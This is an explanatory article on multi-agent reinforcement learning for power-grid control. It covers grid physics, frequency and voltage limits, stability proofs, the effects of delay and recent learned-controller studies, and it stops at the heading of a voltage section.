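# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for power-grid control under physical limits

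## How a power grid stays within limits, and what a learning agent does there

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for power-grid control is an attempt to run parts of an electricity network with many learned controllers, called agents, instead of one central computer or a set of fixed rules. Each agent handles a small piece of equipment or a small area, such as the battery in one house, the inverter that connects one solar array, or the switches in a handful of substations. Developers train the agents by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, until their settings score well on a measure such as cost, wasted energy or time without a blackout. All the agents act on the same physical system, which has limits on frequency, voltage and line flow.

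### Supply, demand and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. Consumers use electricity the instant generators produce it, as the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) staff explains, and each of the four big North American grids is essentially one large machine. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs store energy, but they act as demand while they charge and as supply while they discharge. So supply must equal demand plus the losses in the wires at every moment.

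Conventional power stations turn heavy rotors in step with one another, and the rotors' speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall drains energy from the rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and it rises. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards, compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers empty. In steady operation the frequency is the same across the whole system, so controllers in Lisbon and Warsaw can each measure the system's balance locally. But neither can tell from that measurement who caused an error or who else is about to correct it.

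Grid frequency can fall quickly. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid where 30 identical generators of 1,000 megawatts serve 30,000 megawatts of demand. When one generator fails, the other 29 must each supply about 34 extra megawatts from the energy of their own rotation. If nothing else happens, the frequency drops from 60 to about 59.7 hertz in one second. After roughly two seconds it falls below 59.5 hertz, the level at which most of the United States starts to cut customers off automatically. The energy stored in the rotors, called inertia, gives other controls time to act but does not restore the frequency itself.

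The European Union's guideline on running transmission systems (2017 text, EUR-Lex) sets a narrow normal frequency band for continental Europe, within 0.05 hertz of 50. After a disturbance, the frequency may briefly deviate by up to 0.8 hertz but must settle within 0.2 hertz of 50.

### Voltage and line flows

Voltage is roughly like the pressure in a water pipe, and it varies across the network. Equipment works properly only near its rated voltage, so engineers express voltage as a fraction of the rated value, in units called per unit (p.u.). A voltage of 1.05 p.u. is 5% above the rated value. The voltage at a point changes when power enters or leaves the network nearby. Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth each cycle, supplying the magnetic and electric fields of motors, transformers and cables. It delivers no net energy, but injecting it raises the voltage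 nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

The power at each node affects the voltage at every other node, but the effect weakens with distance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes voltage control as a mixture of a local and a global problem. The paper uses the common limits of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Heavy evening demand can pull a customer's voltage below that range, and rooftop solar panels exporting at midday can push it above. High-voltage lines have different limits. In continental Europe, the EU text allows 0.90 to 1.118 p.u. between 110 and 300 kilovolts, and no more than 1.05 p.u. above 300 kilovolts.

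Current heats a power line, and above a certain flow, called the thermal limit, the line overheats, sags and may fail. The flow on each line depends on the network's electrical properties and on how much power enters and leaves the network at each point, not on contracts.

Suppose three identical lines join towns A, B and C in a triangle, and a generator at A sells 90 megawatts to a buyer at B. The direct path has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the path through C, so it carries twice as much power. Ignoring losses, 60 megawatts flow directly to B and 30 flow through C, which has no part in the sale. In continental Europe, power also takes different paths from those that trades imply, which is part of the reason too little capacity remains for cross-border trade, according to *Evolution of unscheduled flows in continental Europe*, a report by ACER, the EU agency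 for energy regulators. Operators also hold some capacity back because the N−1 security rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component.

The limit that matters most depends on the part of the network. Transmission networks carry bulk power over long distances at high voltage. They form meshes full of triangles like the one above, so line flows are a constant concern. Distribution networks carry power from there to customers, at 10 to 24 kilovolts and, closer to homes, 0.23 to 1 kilovolt in the networks that Wang and colleagues study. They branch like a tree, with one path to each customer, and the usual problem is voltage at the far end of a long branch. Different companies often run the two kinds of network.

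### Layers of control, from seconds to hours

Grids already have many controllers, and most of them act without communicating with each other. They can be grouped by speed. NERC's time ranges after a disturbance are up to about 12 seconds for inertia, 10 to 60 seconds for primary control, 1 to 10 minutes for secondary control, and 10 minutes to hours for tertiary control. The ranges overlap, and primary control actually starts within the first few seconds.

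Primary control works by droop, a fixed local rule under which a generator changes its output in proportion to the measured frequency error. A typical setting is 5%, meaning that an error of 5% of nominal frequency (3 hertz in North America) would change output by the generator's full capacity. For a 100-megawatt machine, a fall of 0.1 hertz therefore raises output by about 3.3 megawatts. The rule needs no communication, and generators with the same setting share the work in proportion to their capacity. It does need headroom, because a machine already at full output cannot add more. It is also slow compared with the two-second collapse above. Denholm and colleagues estimate that conventional plants respond at about 0.3% to 2% of capacity per second. In their worked example that is just fast enough, and the frequency stops falling after about three seconds, slightly above 59.6 hertz.

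Droop stops the fall without bringing the frequency back to nominal. Restoring it is the job of secondary control, mostly through a system called automatic generation control. Each balancing area, the territory in which one operator must match supply and demand, computes a single number, its area control error:

$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ is the actual power flowing out to neighbouring areas and $NI_S$ is the scheduled power; $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency; and $B$, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, sets the area's share of the duty to support frequency. The full version also corrects for meter errors. In NERC's example, an area with a $B$ of −50 has bought 300 megawatts, is drawing 310, and measures 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10, the second adds 5, and the error is −5. The area should generate 5 megawatts more even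 though the frequency is slightly high, because it is taking too much from its neighbours. Engineers worked out this formula by hand to give each of many controllers its own error signal, so that their separate corrections add up to the right total, and designers of learning agents face the same problem.

European rules set deadlines for the same sequence. Primary reserves in continental Europe must be fully active within 30 seconds, and operators have 15 minutes to restore the frequency. Providers must deliver automatic restoration reserves within 5 minutes and manually activated ones within 12.5 minutes, according to the *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

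Dispatch and markets sit above these layers. Companies trade energy ahead of time, and operators then check the resulting flows against the network and order some plants to produce more and others less. The underlying calculation, optimal power flow (OPF), finds the cheapest or least wasteful settings that obey the network's equations and limits. Its strength is that it covers the whole network at once, but Wang and colleagues point out that it needs an accurate model of the grid and takes too long to follow rapid changes.

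Automatic protection relays disconnect a line, a generator or a block of customers within seconds or fractions of a second when a measurement crosses a threshold. Low-frequency load shedding, which disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls too far, is meant to protect the whole system. Many other relays protect only the equipment they are attached to, and a disconnection that saves one machine can leave the rest of the grid worse off.

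Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the collapse to rising voltage. At 12:32:57, generators totalling 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across several provinces. Some of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and tripped others. Small household solar units also disconnected. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding operated as designed but could not help, because disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. The panel found no single root cause. Contributing factors included slow manual switching of voltage-control equipment, protection settings that did not meet requirements, and solar and wind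 plants whose reactive power did not respond to voltage because it stayed in a fixed ratio to their active power.

### Inverters and prosumers

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices with no rotor locked to the grid's frequency. When they displace conventional generators, the grid's inertia falls. Denholm and colleagues add wind to their example until it meets 30% of the day's demand, then remove a generator at four in the morning, when demand is low and few conventional generators are running. If operators change nothing, the frequency drops below the load-shedding threshold.

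Inverters can measure a frequency deviation and respond many times faster than a steam valve, provided that they have power in reserve. Texas has for years paid large industrial customers to disconnect automatically at low frequency, which they can do in under half a second, and wind supplied 58% of the power on its grid at one point in 2019. The more lasting change is that software determines how an inverter responds, whereas a rotor's response follows from its mass. A learned policy is one option for that software.

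A prosumer is a household or business that both consumes and produces electricity, typically with solar panels and perhaps a battery or a car charger. Power in a distribution network used to flow only outward from the substation, but on a sunny day it can now flow back toward it. The number of devices worth controlling has also grown from hundreds of power stations to potentially millions of small units, most of which the transmission operator cannot observe.

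These small units can help keep the grid within one limit while breaking another. If thousands of home batteries discharge together to support a falling frequency, as the transmission operator requested, they may push the voltage on some residential street above its allowed range. Article 182 of the EU guideline addresses this risk by giving distribution operators the right to limit or exclude reserves from units on their networks for technical reasons such as location, and to set temporary limits before the reserves are activated.

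Wang and colleagues argue for learning agents by comparing them with the two existing methods. OPF uses data from the whole network but is slow, while droop is fast but uses only measurements at its own terminals, so its result is often poor for the network as a whole. A trained neural network computes its answer almost instantly from limited measurements, and its training can take the whole network into account. They also count it as an advantage that the agents need no exact model of the grid. This holds for the learning algorithm, but the agents learn in a simulator, and somebody has to build an accurate one.

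### What an agent is

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step $t$ an agent receives an observation, the measurements available to it, and chooses an action, a setting for the equipment it controls. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. The environment (here the grid, or a simulation of it) moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$, a number that the designer has defined to be high when things go well. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

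$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over possible outcomes under that policy, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a reward a little over eight hours away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. This matters for a battery that should charge at noon for use in the evening.

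*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limits that a safe agent must respect: bounds on the action itself, such as a generator's maximum output, and bounds on the resulting state, such as voltages and line flows. Action bounds are easy to enforce because a designer can restrict what the agent can output. Keeping the next state within limits is harder because the grid responds nonlinearly and the agent has to anticipate that response.

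With several agents the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, r, \Omega, \rho, \gamma \rangle$$

and the solar inverters of Wang and colleagues show what each symbol stands for. $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of agents, one for each inverter. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the network: the active and reactive power of every load, the output of every solar unit and the voltage at every node. $\mathcal{O}_i$ contains the observations of agent $i$, which in this case are the measurements from its own region. The network operator collects them and sends them to all the agents there, so "local" still requires some communication. $\Omega$ describes the error of the sensors, $\rho$ the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$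 is the discount factor from before.

$\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of actions. Each agent picks a number $a_i$ between $-c$ and $c$, and its inverter then produces reactive power

$$q_i = a_i\sqrt{(s_i^{\max})^2 - p_i^2}$$

where $s_i^{\max}$ is the capacity of the inverter and $p_i$ the active power from its panels. Positive values inject reactive power and negative values absorb it. The square root has an awkward consequence. An inverter with a capacity of 5 kilovolt-amperes whose panels produce 4 kilowatts has room for at most 3 kilovars (the unit of reactive power). At 5 kilowatts it has room for none. In full sun, when exports push the voltage up and the network most needs inverters to absorb reactive power, an inverter sized to match its panels can contribute least.

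$\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The simulator uses the network's equations to compute the new voltages from the actions of all the inverters, then changes the loads at random. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions. The reward $r$ is the same for every agent. It subtracts an average penalty for voltages away from their reference value and a smaller penalty for the reactive power used. A shared reward suits equipment that serves the network. Households that trade to lower their own bills each have their own reward, which turns the model into a game in which one agent may gain at another's expense.

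Each agent in this model must act on its own observations, but developers can use more information during training. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in the simulator, a second network, the critic, receives information about the whole system and estimates how good the current situation is for the agents collectively. Training uses this estimate to improve each policy. After training, the critic is no longer needed and each policy runs alone.

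The gap between training and operation can be large. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite for transmission-grid agents, built on the simulation software of the French operator RTE. Its largest grid has 118 substations, and its full state consists of 4,460 numbers. One of the agents that switch equipment on this grid controls four substations and, in the strictly local setting, observes only 61 numbers. Any coordination it shows in operation must come from behavior already in its policy, which happened to fit the behavior of the other agents during training.

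The agents in this field differ mainly in how often they act and which limit their actions could violate. Those in *MARL2GRID-TR* act every five minutes. Household agents tend to act at metering and trading intervals; *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), for example, applies multi-agent learning to decentralised local energy markets. The intervals in the other rows are typical values.

| Agent | What it observes | What it controls | How often it acts | Limit it can break |
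|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household battery or car charger | Own demand, solar output, battery charge, prices | Charging, discharging, timing of demand | Commonly every 15 to 60 minutes | Voltage and transformer or line loading in the neighbourhood |
| Solar inverter | Voltages and power flows nearby or in its region | Reactive power, sometimes a cut in active power | Every few minutes or faster | Voltage |
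| Generator or battery on frequency duty | Local frequency, sometimes the area control error | Active power | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | Frequency |
| Substation switching agent | Line loadings, generation and demand at its substations | Which lines are in service, and which equipment joins which busbar (a shared conductor in the substation) | Every 5 minutes | Thermal limits of lines |
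| Redispatch agent | Generation, demand and line loadings, often for the whole grid | Output of generators and storage, cuts in wind and solar | Every 5 minutes | Thermal limits, and the balance of supply and demand |

### Limits on the joint action

The triangle of towns shows how such agents can overload lines when they decide separately. Suppose each line has a thermal limit of 80 megawatts, and one agent controls the generator at A and another controls the one at C, both selling to B. If only A sells 90 megawatts, the line from A to B carries 60 and the other two carry 30. If only C sells 90, the line from C to B carries 60 and the other two carry 30. If both sell 90, each line into B carries 60 megawatts from one seller and 30 from the other. That puts both lines 10 megawatts over their limit, though either sale alone would have been safe.

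Writing $p_A$ and $p_C$ for the two sales, the limits on the lines into B are

$$\tfrac{2}{3}p_A + \tfrac{1}{3}p_C \le 80, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}p_A + \tfrac{2}{3}p_C \le 80$$

Each inequality contains both agents' actions, so the most that A can safely sell depends on how much C sells. It is 120 megawatts if C sells nothing, 80 if C sells 80, and 40 if C sells 100. Voltage limits on a street of solar inverters and frequency limits across a continent also apply to the joint action, which is the combination of everything the agents do at one moment. No single agent chooses that combination. Marchesini and colleagues heard the same concern from transmission operators while designing their simulated tests, in which current multi-agent methods struggled. The Iberian collapse had the same structure, although no learning agents were involved. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) concludes from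 it that local developments can affect the whole system.

Capping each seller at 80 megawatts makes every combination of their choices safe without coordination, whatever the two agents have learned. But the cap also prevents A from selling another 40 megawatts whenever C is idle, and the unused margin could be far larger on a real network with hundreds of agents and changing weather. To use that margin safely, A needs some information about C, either when it acts or built into its policy beforehand.

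## Frequency: many controllers keeping one balance

Each agent can get some of that information from frequency without communicating, since a local reading shows the balance of the whole system, though not what the other agents are about to do. Most of the relevant physics fits into one equation, so it is possible to work out unusually precisely how far agents can get on this signal alone.

### The swing equation

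For a node $i$ of the network, the swing equation is

$$2H_i\frac{d\omega_i}{dt} = p_i - D_i\,\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the deviation of the local frequency from nominal, in per unit, so $-0.01$ on a 50-hertz grid means 49.5 hertz. The left side is the inertia term. The inertia constant $H_i$, in seconds, is the energy in the spinning rotors divided by their rated power. With $H_i=5$, the rotors hold enough energy to supply full rated power for five seconds. The factor 2 appears because a rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% slowdown releases about 2% of the energy.

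On the right, $p_i$ is generation minus demand at the node. The damping term $D_i\omega_i$ covers equipment that reacts to frequency without any agent, such as motors that draw less power when they turn more slowly. The agent contributes $u_i$, which by the usual convention is positive when it takes power out of the grid, as a charging battery does. The agent should therefore make $u_i$ positive when the frequency is high and negative when it is low.

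The sum is the power that leaves node $i$ along its lines. The angle $\theta_i$ is how far the node's alternating voltage has advanced in its cycle, and $B_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between $i$ and $j$. Power flows from the node that is ahead to the node that is behind. The flow grows with the difference between their angles up to 90 degrees and shrinks beyond that, which is why generators whose angles drift too far apart lose synchronism.

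Adding the equation up over all nodes makes the line flows cancel, because what leaves one node arrives at another. If the nodes also swing together, a single equation describes the whole grid:

$$2H\frac{d\omega}{dt} = p - D\,\omega - u(\omega)$$

Suppose an isolated 50-hertz grid carries 30 gigawatts and loses a 1-gigawatt power station, so that $p$ drops to $-1/30$. With $H=5$, the frequency starts to fall at about 0.17 hertz per second and, without any response, would reach 49.0 hertz in 6 seconds. With $H=2$, it starts to fall at 0.42 hertz per second and would reach 49.0 hertz in 2.4 seconds. The American example from Denholm and colleagues has an inertia constant between these two, about 3.3 seconds.

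The annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code for grid emergencies, requires automatic disconnection of customers in continental Europe to start when frequency falls to 49.0 hertz, with 5% of national load. By 48.0 hertz the total must reach 45%, in at least six steps. Disconnection starts at slightly lower frequencies elsewhere, at 48.7 to 48.8 hertz in the Nordic system, 48.8 in Great Britain and 48.85 in Ireland.

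### A condition that each agent can meet alone

An inverter's response to frequency deviation doesn't have to be linear, as it is in droop control. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) trained neural networks to find better response curves. They showed that if each agent's output $u_i$ always increases with its local frequency deviation, the grid has exactly one steady state and returns to it at an exponential rate. They also set the output to zero at zero deviation, so that agents do nothing when the frequency is normal.

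The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere, and always falling.

1. In a steady state every node has the same deviation $\omega^*$. Summing the swing equation gives $\sum_i p_i = \sum_i u_i(\omega^*) + \omega^*\sum_i D_i$. The right side rises with $\omega^*$, so only one value can satisfy it.
2. Define $V$ as the kinetic energy of the speed deviations $\omega_i - \omega^*$, plus the potential energy in the angles between nodes, which act like stretched springs, plus a small extra term. As long as connected nodes stay within 90 degrees of each other, $V$ is positive everywhere except at the steady state.
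3. Differentiate $V$ over time. The springs only turn kinetic energy into potential energy and back, so their contributions cancel. Leaving out the small extra term and constant factors, what remains is
$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\sum_i D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2 - \sum_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)\bigl(u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\bigr)$$
If $u_i$ rises with $\omega_i$, the two brackets in the second sum always have the same sign. No agent can then add energy to the swing.
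4. This expression is zero at any moment when all the frequencies agree but the angles are still wrong. The small extra term in $V$ covers those moments. With it, $V$ falls at a rate of at least $cV$ for some positive constant $c$, which gives the exponential decay.

The second sum in step 3 has one term per agent, and each term contains only that agent's own curve. Different companies could therefore train their agents separately, and checking each curve on its own would be enough for the whole group. That would not work for the two sellers in the triangle of towns, because what one could safely sell depended on the other. The condition also contains no line strengths or inertia constants, so it still holds after a line is lost, provided the remaining network still has a steady state with angles below 90 degrees.

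That result is strong, but it assumes a simplified grid in which lines have no resistance, voltages stay fixed, reactive power plays no part, and every agent reacts instantly. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) lists nearly the same assumptions and calls them standard for transmission networks. They suit low-voltage street networks, where many of the batteries are, much less well. The Iberian collapse started with rising voltages, which this model holds constant. The theorem also covers every start within the 90-degree range, but its energy argument needs the angles to stay there, and a large enough difference in speed between two generators would push them out. Voltage control has a related condition on each inverter's curve, with a limit on its steepness when the inverters act in discrete steps.

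A stable grid can still go outside its frequency limits. An agent that does nothing also meets the stability condition, because it cannot add energy to a swing. In the 30-gigawatt example, if demand drops 1% for each 1% fall in frequency and nothing else responds, the frequency settles at about 48.3 hertz. That is a stable steady state, but the grid would go through several steps of load shedding before reaching it. The agents have to learn in training to keep the dip small.

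Cui and colleagues build the condition into the network so that training cannot break it. Each agent has one hidden layer, whose neurons switch on one after another as the deviation grows. The output is a chain of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is the sum of the weights switched on so far. For slopes of 10, 30 and 5, the weights would be 10, +20 and −25. Training adjusts the slopes rather than the weights. The code keeps the slopes from going negative and computes the weights from them. A mirror-image set of neurons handles low frequencies, and a final step clips the output to what the equipment can deliver. The curve therefore never slopes downwards, whatever values training arrives at. Even with this restriction, a network with enough neurons can approximate any bounded, smooth curve of this type as closely as desired.

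### Why a good training score does not show stability

Cui and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on the New England system, a standard model with 39 buses (nodes) and ten generators. Training minimised the sum of the largest frequency deviation at each generator and a small penalty for control effort. Each of the 600 training rounds used 800 simulated trajectories from random starting points. They trained one set of agents with the stability condition and one without it.

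Both losses converged, although the constrained agents learned faster and reached a lower final loss. When the researchers ran both sets after training, the constrained agents settled the grid, while the unconstrained ones drove it into large oscillations that could not have been predicted from their training curve. The constrained agents improved modestly on ordinary droop control with optimised settings. After a sudden rise in load, they held the frequency about as well with less control effort, and over random starting conditions their average loss was about 11% lower.

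A controller can score well and still be unstable, partly because the trajectories lasted only two seconds (200 steps of 0.01 seconds). An oscillation of 0.001 hertz that grows by half every second reaches only 0.002 hertz in that time, which is too small to notice beside starting deviations of up to 0.1 hertz. After about 17 seconds it reaches 1 hertz, the deviation at which load shedding begins in continental Europe. Averaging also hides rare failures. If one starting point in 10,000 leads to divergence, more than nine out of ten batches of 800 contain no such case, and one that does appear barely changes the gradient.

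Longer simulations help, but it is hard to know how long is enough. Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2015) ran each simulation in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control* for 1,500 seconds because, for some settings, a disturbance died away fairly quickly and then grew again. A proof avoids this problem by covering every state in a region, including those nobody simulated, but it holds for the model and not necessarily for the grid.

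### What delay does

Of the assumptions behind the theorem, the instant reaction is the one that a real device most plainly violates. A meter needs time to measure frequency, a controller may wait for its next step or for a message, and the equipment needs time to change its output. Let all of this add up to a delay $\tau$, and let the agents together supply power in proportion to the frequency deviation with a total gain $K$. For a single bus without damping, the deviation from the steady state then follows

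$$2H\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -K\,\omega(t-\tau), \qquad \text{which is stable only if } \frac{K\tau}{2H} < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

At the stability boundary, the frequency keeps swinging by the same amount, and the delay is exactly a quarter of a full cycle. So the agents push hardest just as the frequency passes through its target, which carries it over to the other side. With a longer delay, each swing is larger than the one before.

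A gain of 20 corresponds to the 5% droop setting common among generators. The table shows the effect of this gain and a stronger gain of 50 on the grid that lost 1 of its 30 gigawatts.

| Inertia constant $H$ | Total gain $K$ | Frequency after the grid settles | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 20 | 49.92 Hz | 0.79 s |
| 2 s | 20 | 49.92 Hz | 0.31 s |
| 5 s | 50 | 49.97 Hz | 0.31 s |
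| 2 s | 50 | 49.97 Hz | 0.13 s |

Higher gain keeps the frequency closer to 50 hertz, so an agent whose reward penalises deviations has a reason to learn a steep curve. But higher gain and lower inertia both shorten the delay that the grid can tolerate, so low-inertia grids, where a fast response is most useful, also tolerate the least delay.

The gain $K$ is a total over all agents. Suppose twenty identical agents each contribute a gain of 1 to a grid with $H=2$, and each reacts after 0.2 seconds. The grid is stable because the delay limit is 0.31 seconds. Then an operator connects thirty more agents of the same kind. The limit drops to 0.13 seconds and the grid begins to oscillate, although no agent has changed its policy and every agent satisfies the condition of Cui and colleagues. Their theorem doesn't limit how steep a curve may be, but with delay the total steepness needs a limit,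 so the agents face the same problem as the two sellers. A fixed cap on each agent's slope would work, but it would again waste margin whenever most of the agents are disconnected.

Damping that acts without delay helps, and if it is at least as strong as the delayed response, the single-bus grid is stable for any delay. But the natural damping from customers' equipment has a gain of around 1, far below the 20 or 50 that agents might add.

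A real network can also oscillate internally, with generators swinging against each other, and delay affects those swings differently. Schäfer and colleagues studied a scheme in which the electricity price depends on the local frequency, so that households use less when frequency is low, without communicating with each other. Their main simulated case has one large producer connected to three consumers. The destabilizing delay in this case is about half the period of an internal swing, because a damping force that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the direction of motion. The network was unstable at delays near 1 second, and stable and unstable ranges alternated as the delay increased. Responding to the average frequency over the last 2 seconds removed the unstable ranges for all delays up to 7 seconds.

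However, averaging does not always improve stability. Their responses were gentle, equivalent to a gain of only 2.5 at $H=5$. With a gain of 20 at the same inertia, averaging shortens the longest stable delay in the single-bus equation from 0.79 to about 0.12 seconds, because an average over two seconds is itself a delay of about one second. Even with the gentle responses, delays above roughly 8.7 seconds made the whole grid swing together. The single-bus equation gives the same figure once it includes their damping. *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (2019), which models the delay in the slower secondary control of a European-style grid, also cautions that averaging past measurements cannot guarantee stability.

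Schäfer and colleagues cite a European limit of 2 seconds on the initial delay of power plants, which in practice respond much sooner. They expect future communication to add several hundred milliseconds. Large conventional grids can tolerate a delay of that size, but in the low-inertia rows of the table it would equal or exceed the allowed delay.

### Restoring 50 hertz and sharing the effort

Agents that respond in proportion to the deviation, as droop control does, leave the frequency slightly off target, at 49.92 hertz in the first row of the table. To get back to 50, the agents have to keep adding power until the error is gone. If each agent does this on its own, raising its output whenever its meter reads low, the frequency recovers. But any split of the missing gigawatt satisfies this rule, so the fastest agents end up supplying most of it, however expensive they are. Worse, if two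 meters disagree by a thousandth of a hertz, no frequency reads as 50 on both, so one agent raises its output indefinitely while the other lowers its own.

The agents therefore need to communicate, and in the method that Jiang and colleagues extend, they share their marginal costs (the cost of one more unit of power). Each agent keeps a running total $s_i$ and updates it using two errors, the local frequency deviation and the difference between its marginal cost and those of the agents it communicates with. The totals stop changing only when the frequency is nominal and all the marginal costs are equal. Equal marginal costs also minimize the total cost of supplying the power. If two generators must replace 1,000 megawatts and the first one's marginal cost climbs twice as fast as the second's, the first supplies 333 megawatts and the second 667.

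In the last step, a trained neural network turns $s_i$ into power. Jiang and colleagues prove that any continuous, bounded-slope curve that rises with $s_i$ and passes through zero preserves both the stability and the final sharing, if the agents' cost curves have the same shape up to a scaling factor. Training can therefore focus on the first seconds after a disturbance. In their simulation on the New England system, demand jumped by 300 megawatts at each of three buses, and the frequency returned to nominal with equal marginal costs. The frequency also dipped less than in a grid with no additional control, but that was the only comparison, so the test does not show how much the learned curve improves on the classic linear one.

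*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. Its controller treats the physics of the grid and the agents' updates as one algorithm that solves a cost-minimisation problem, and neighbouring nodes exchange a price-like signal. The learned part is again a rising curve. In a simulated disturbance at five buses of the New England system, the learned controller converged in 4.38 seconds, compared with 7.07 for its linear counterpart, and had a 6% smaller frequency dip and an 8% lower cost.

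The training loss used by Yu and colleagues also partly addresses the short-trajectory problem. It multiplies the squared frequency error by $e^{3t}$, so an error after two seconds counts about 400 times as much as the same error at the start, and a slowly growing oscillation is penalized heavily. Their stability proof, unlike that of Cui and colleagues, holds from any starting point, but only because they replace the sine in the swing equation with a straight line, so generators in their model cannot fall out of step. The controller also needs the grid's inertia and line parameters, and the proof, like that of Jiang and colleagues, does not include communication delay.

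### Holding a frequency limit in a microgrid

A microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, has little inertia and few generators, so the first dip in frequency after a disturbance matters more than the value it settles at. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to control wind turbines so that they hold the frequency above 59.5 hertz by briefly drawing energy from their rotors. The network learns by imitation instead of trial and error. For each of many simulated disturbances, an optimiser that is given the disturbance computes the smallest turbine response that respects the limit, and the network learns to reproduce that response from local measurements alone.

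A controller trained to copy a stable expert can still be unstable. Kamal and colleagues first showed this with a linear controller, which kept the first frequency dip within the limit but then diverged. When they added a stability constraint to the training, the linear controller settled. It could not imitate the expert across disturbances of different sizes, though, so they moved to a neural network, which also needed a stability constraint. Their method encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and requires a Lyapunov function to fall at every step for anything between the lines. Solvers can check this requirement efficiently. Training alternates between copying the expert and moving the weights towards values that pass the check.

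They tested the result in a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators, each with an inertia constant of 1 second, and three wind turbines. After a power imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the learned controller and to about 59.5 hertz with it. A second learned controller at another bus also kept its generator within the limit, with no communication between the two controllers.

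The word "guaranteed" in the title overstates the result. The proof covers only a simplified linear model of a single generator and turbine, so the evidence for two controllers, the case relevant to multi-agent control, comes from simulation. The constraint guarantees stability but not the 59.5-hertz limit, and some trajectories dipped slightly below that limit in tests on the simplified model. Kamal and colleagues argue that such dips are too short to trigger load shedding and suggest a stricter limit as a margin. Checking each action before it reaches the equipment would also help protect the limit. The researchers also set small network outputs to zero, because the network does not output exactly zero when the grid is calm. The proof does not cover this step, which caused a visible jump in one turbine's power.

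### Sharing measurements after a fault

A short circuit on a transmission line creates a harder problem. Generators near the fault speed up relative to the rest and may fall out of step within seconds. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) places an agent with a fast battery at each of the ten generators of the simulated New England system. Each agent observes its generator's frequency and angle, its own previous action, and the frequencies of the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to its own. The choice of these two changes with each fault, because a disconnected line changes the connections.

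The agents first imitated a classical local controller, so that they did not start out by crashing the grid in every episode. They then learned from a shared reward through centralised training with decentralised execution. Every 100 episodes, the algorithm merged the ten policies into a weighted average and gave each agent a copy, which the agent then adapted to its own generator because the generators differ greatly in inertia.

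The tests covered eight fault locations, three of them absent from training, with three fault durations each. The agents stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, in 11.95 seconds on average. A central controller with data from the entire grid also succeeded every time but took 43.24 seconds and used 7 to 14 times as much power. The classical local controller failed in every trial. The agents' times ranged from 1.1 seconds for the easiest fault to 31 seconds for the hardest, and the three new locations took between 7 and 12 seconds.

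Al-Refai and colleagues attribute the success to the agents' data on neighbours' frequencies. That is plausible, but they did not train agents without that data, and they leave measuring each component's separate effect to later work. Their definition of success is also lenient. A trial counts as stabilised once every generator stays within 0.01 p.u. for 20 steps, or within 0.6 hertz for a fifth of a second on a 60-hertz system.

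The result rests on 24 trials, without a stability proof. Each agent computes an action in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but it must first receive its neighbours' measurements over a network. Al-Refai and colleagues name communication delay, lost messages and corrupted measurements as open problems, and their simulations include none of them.

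## Voltage: inverters that are stable alone and unstable together

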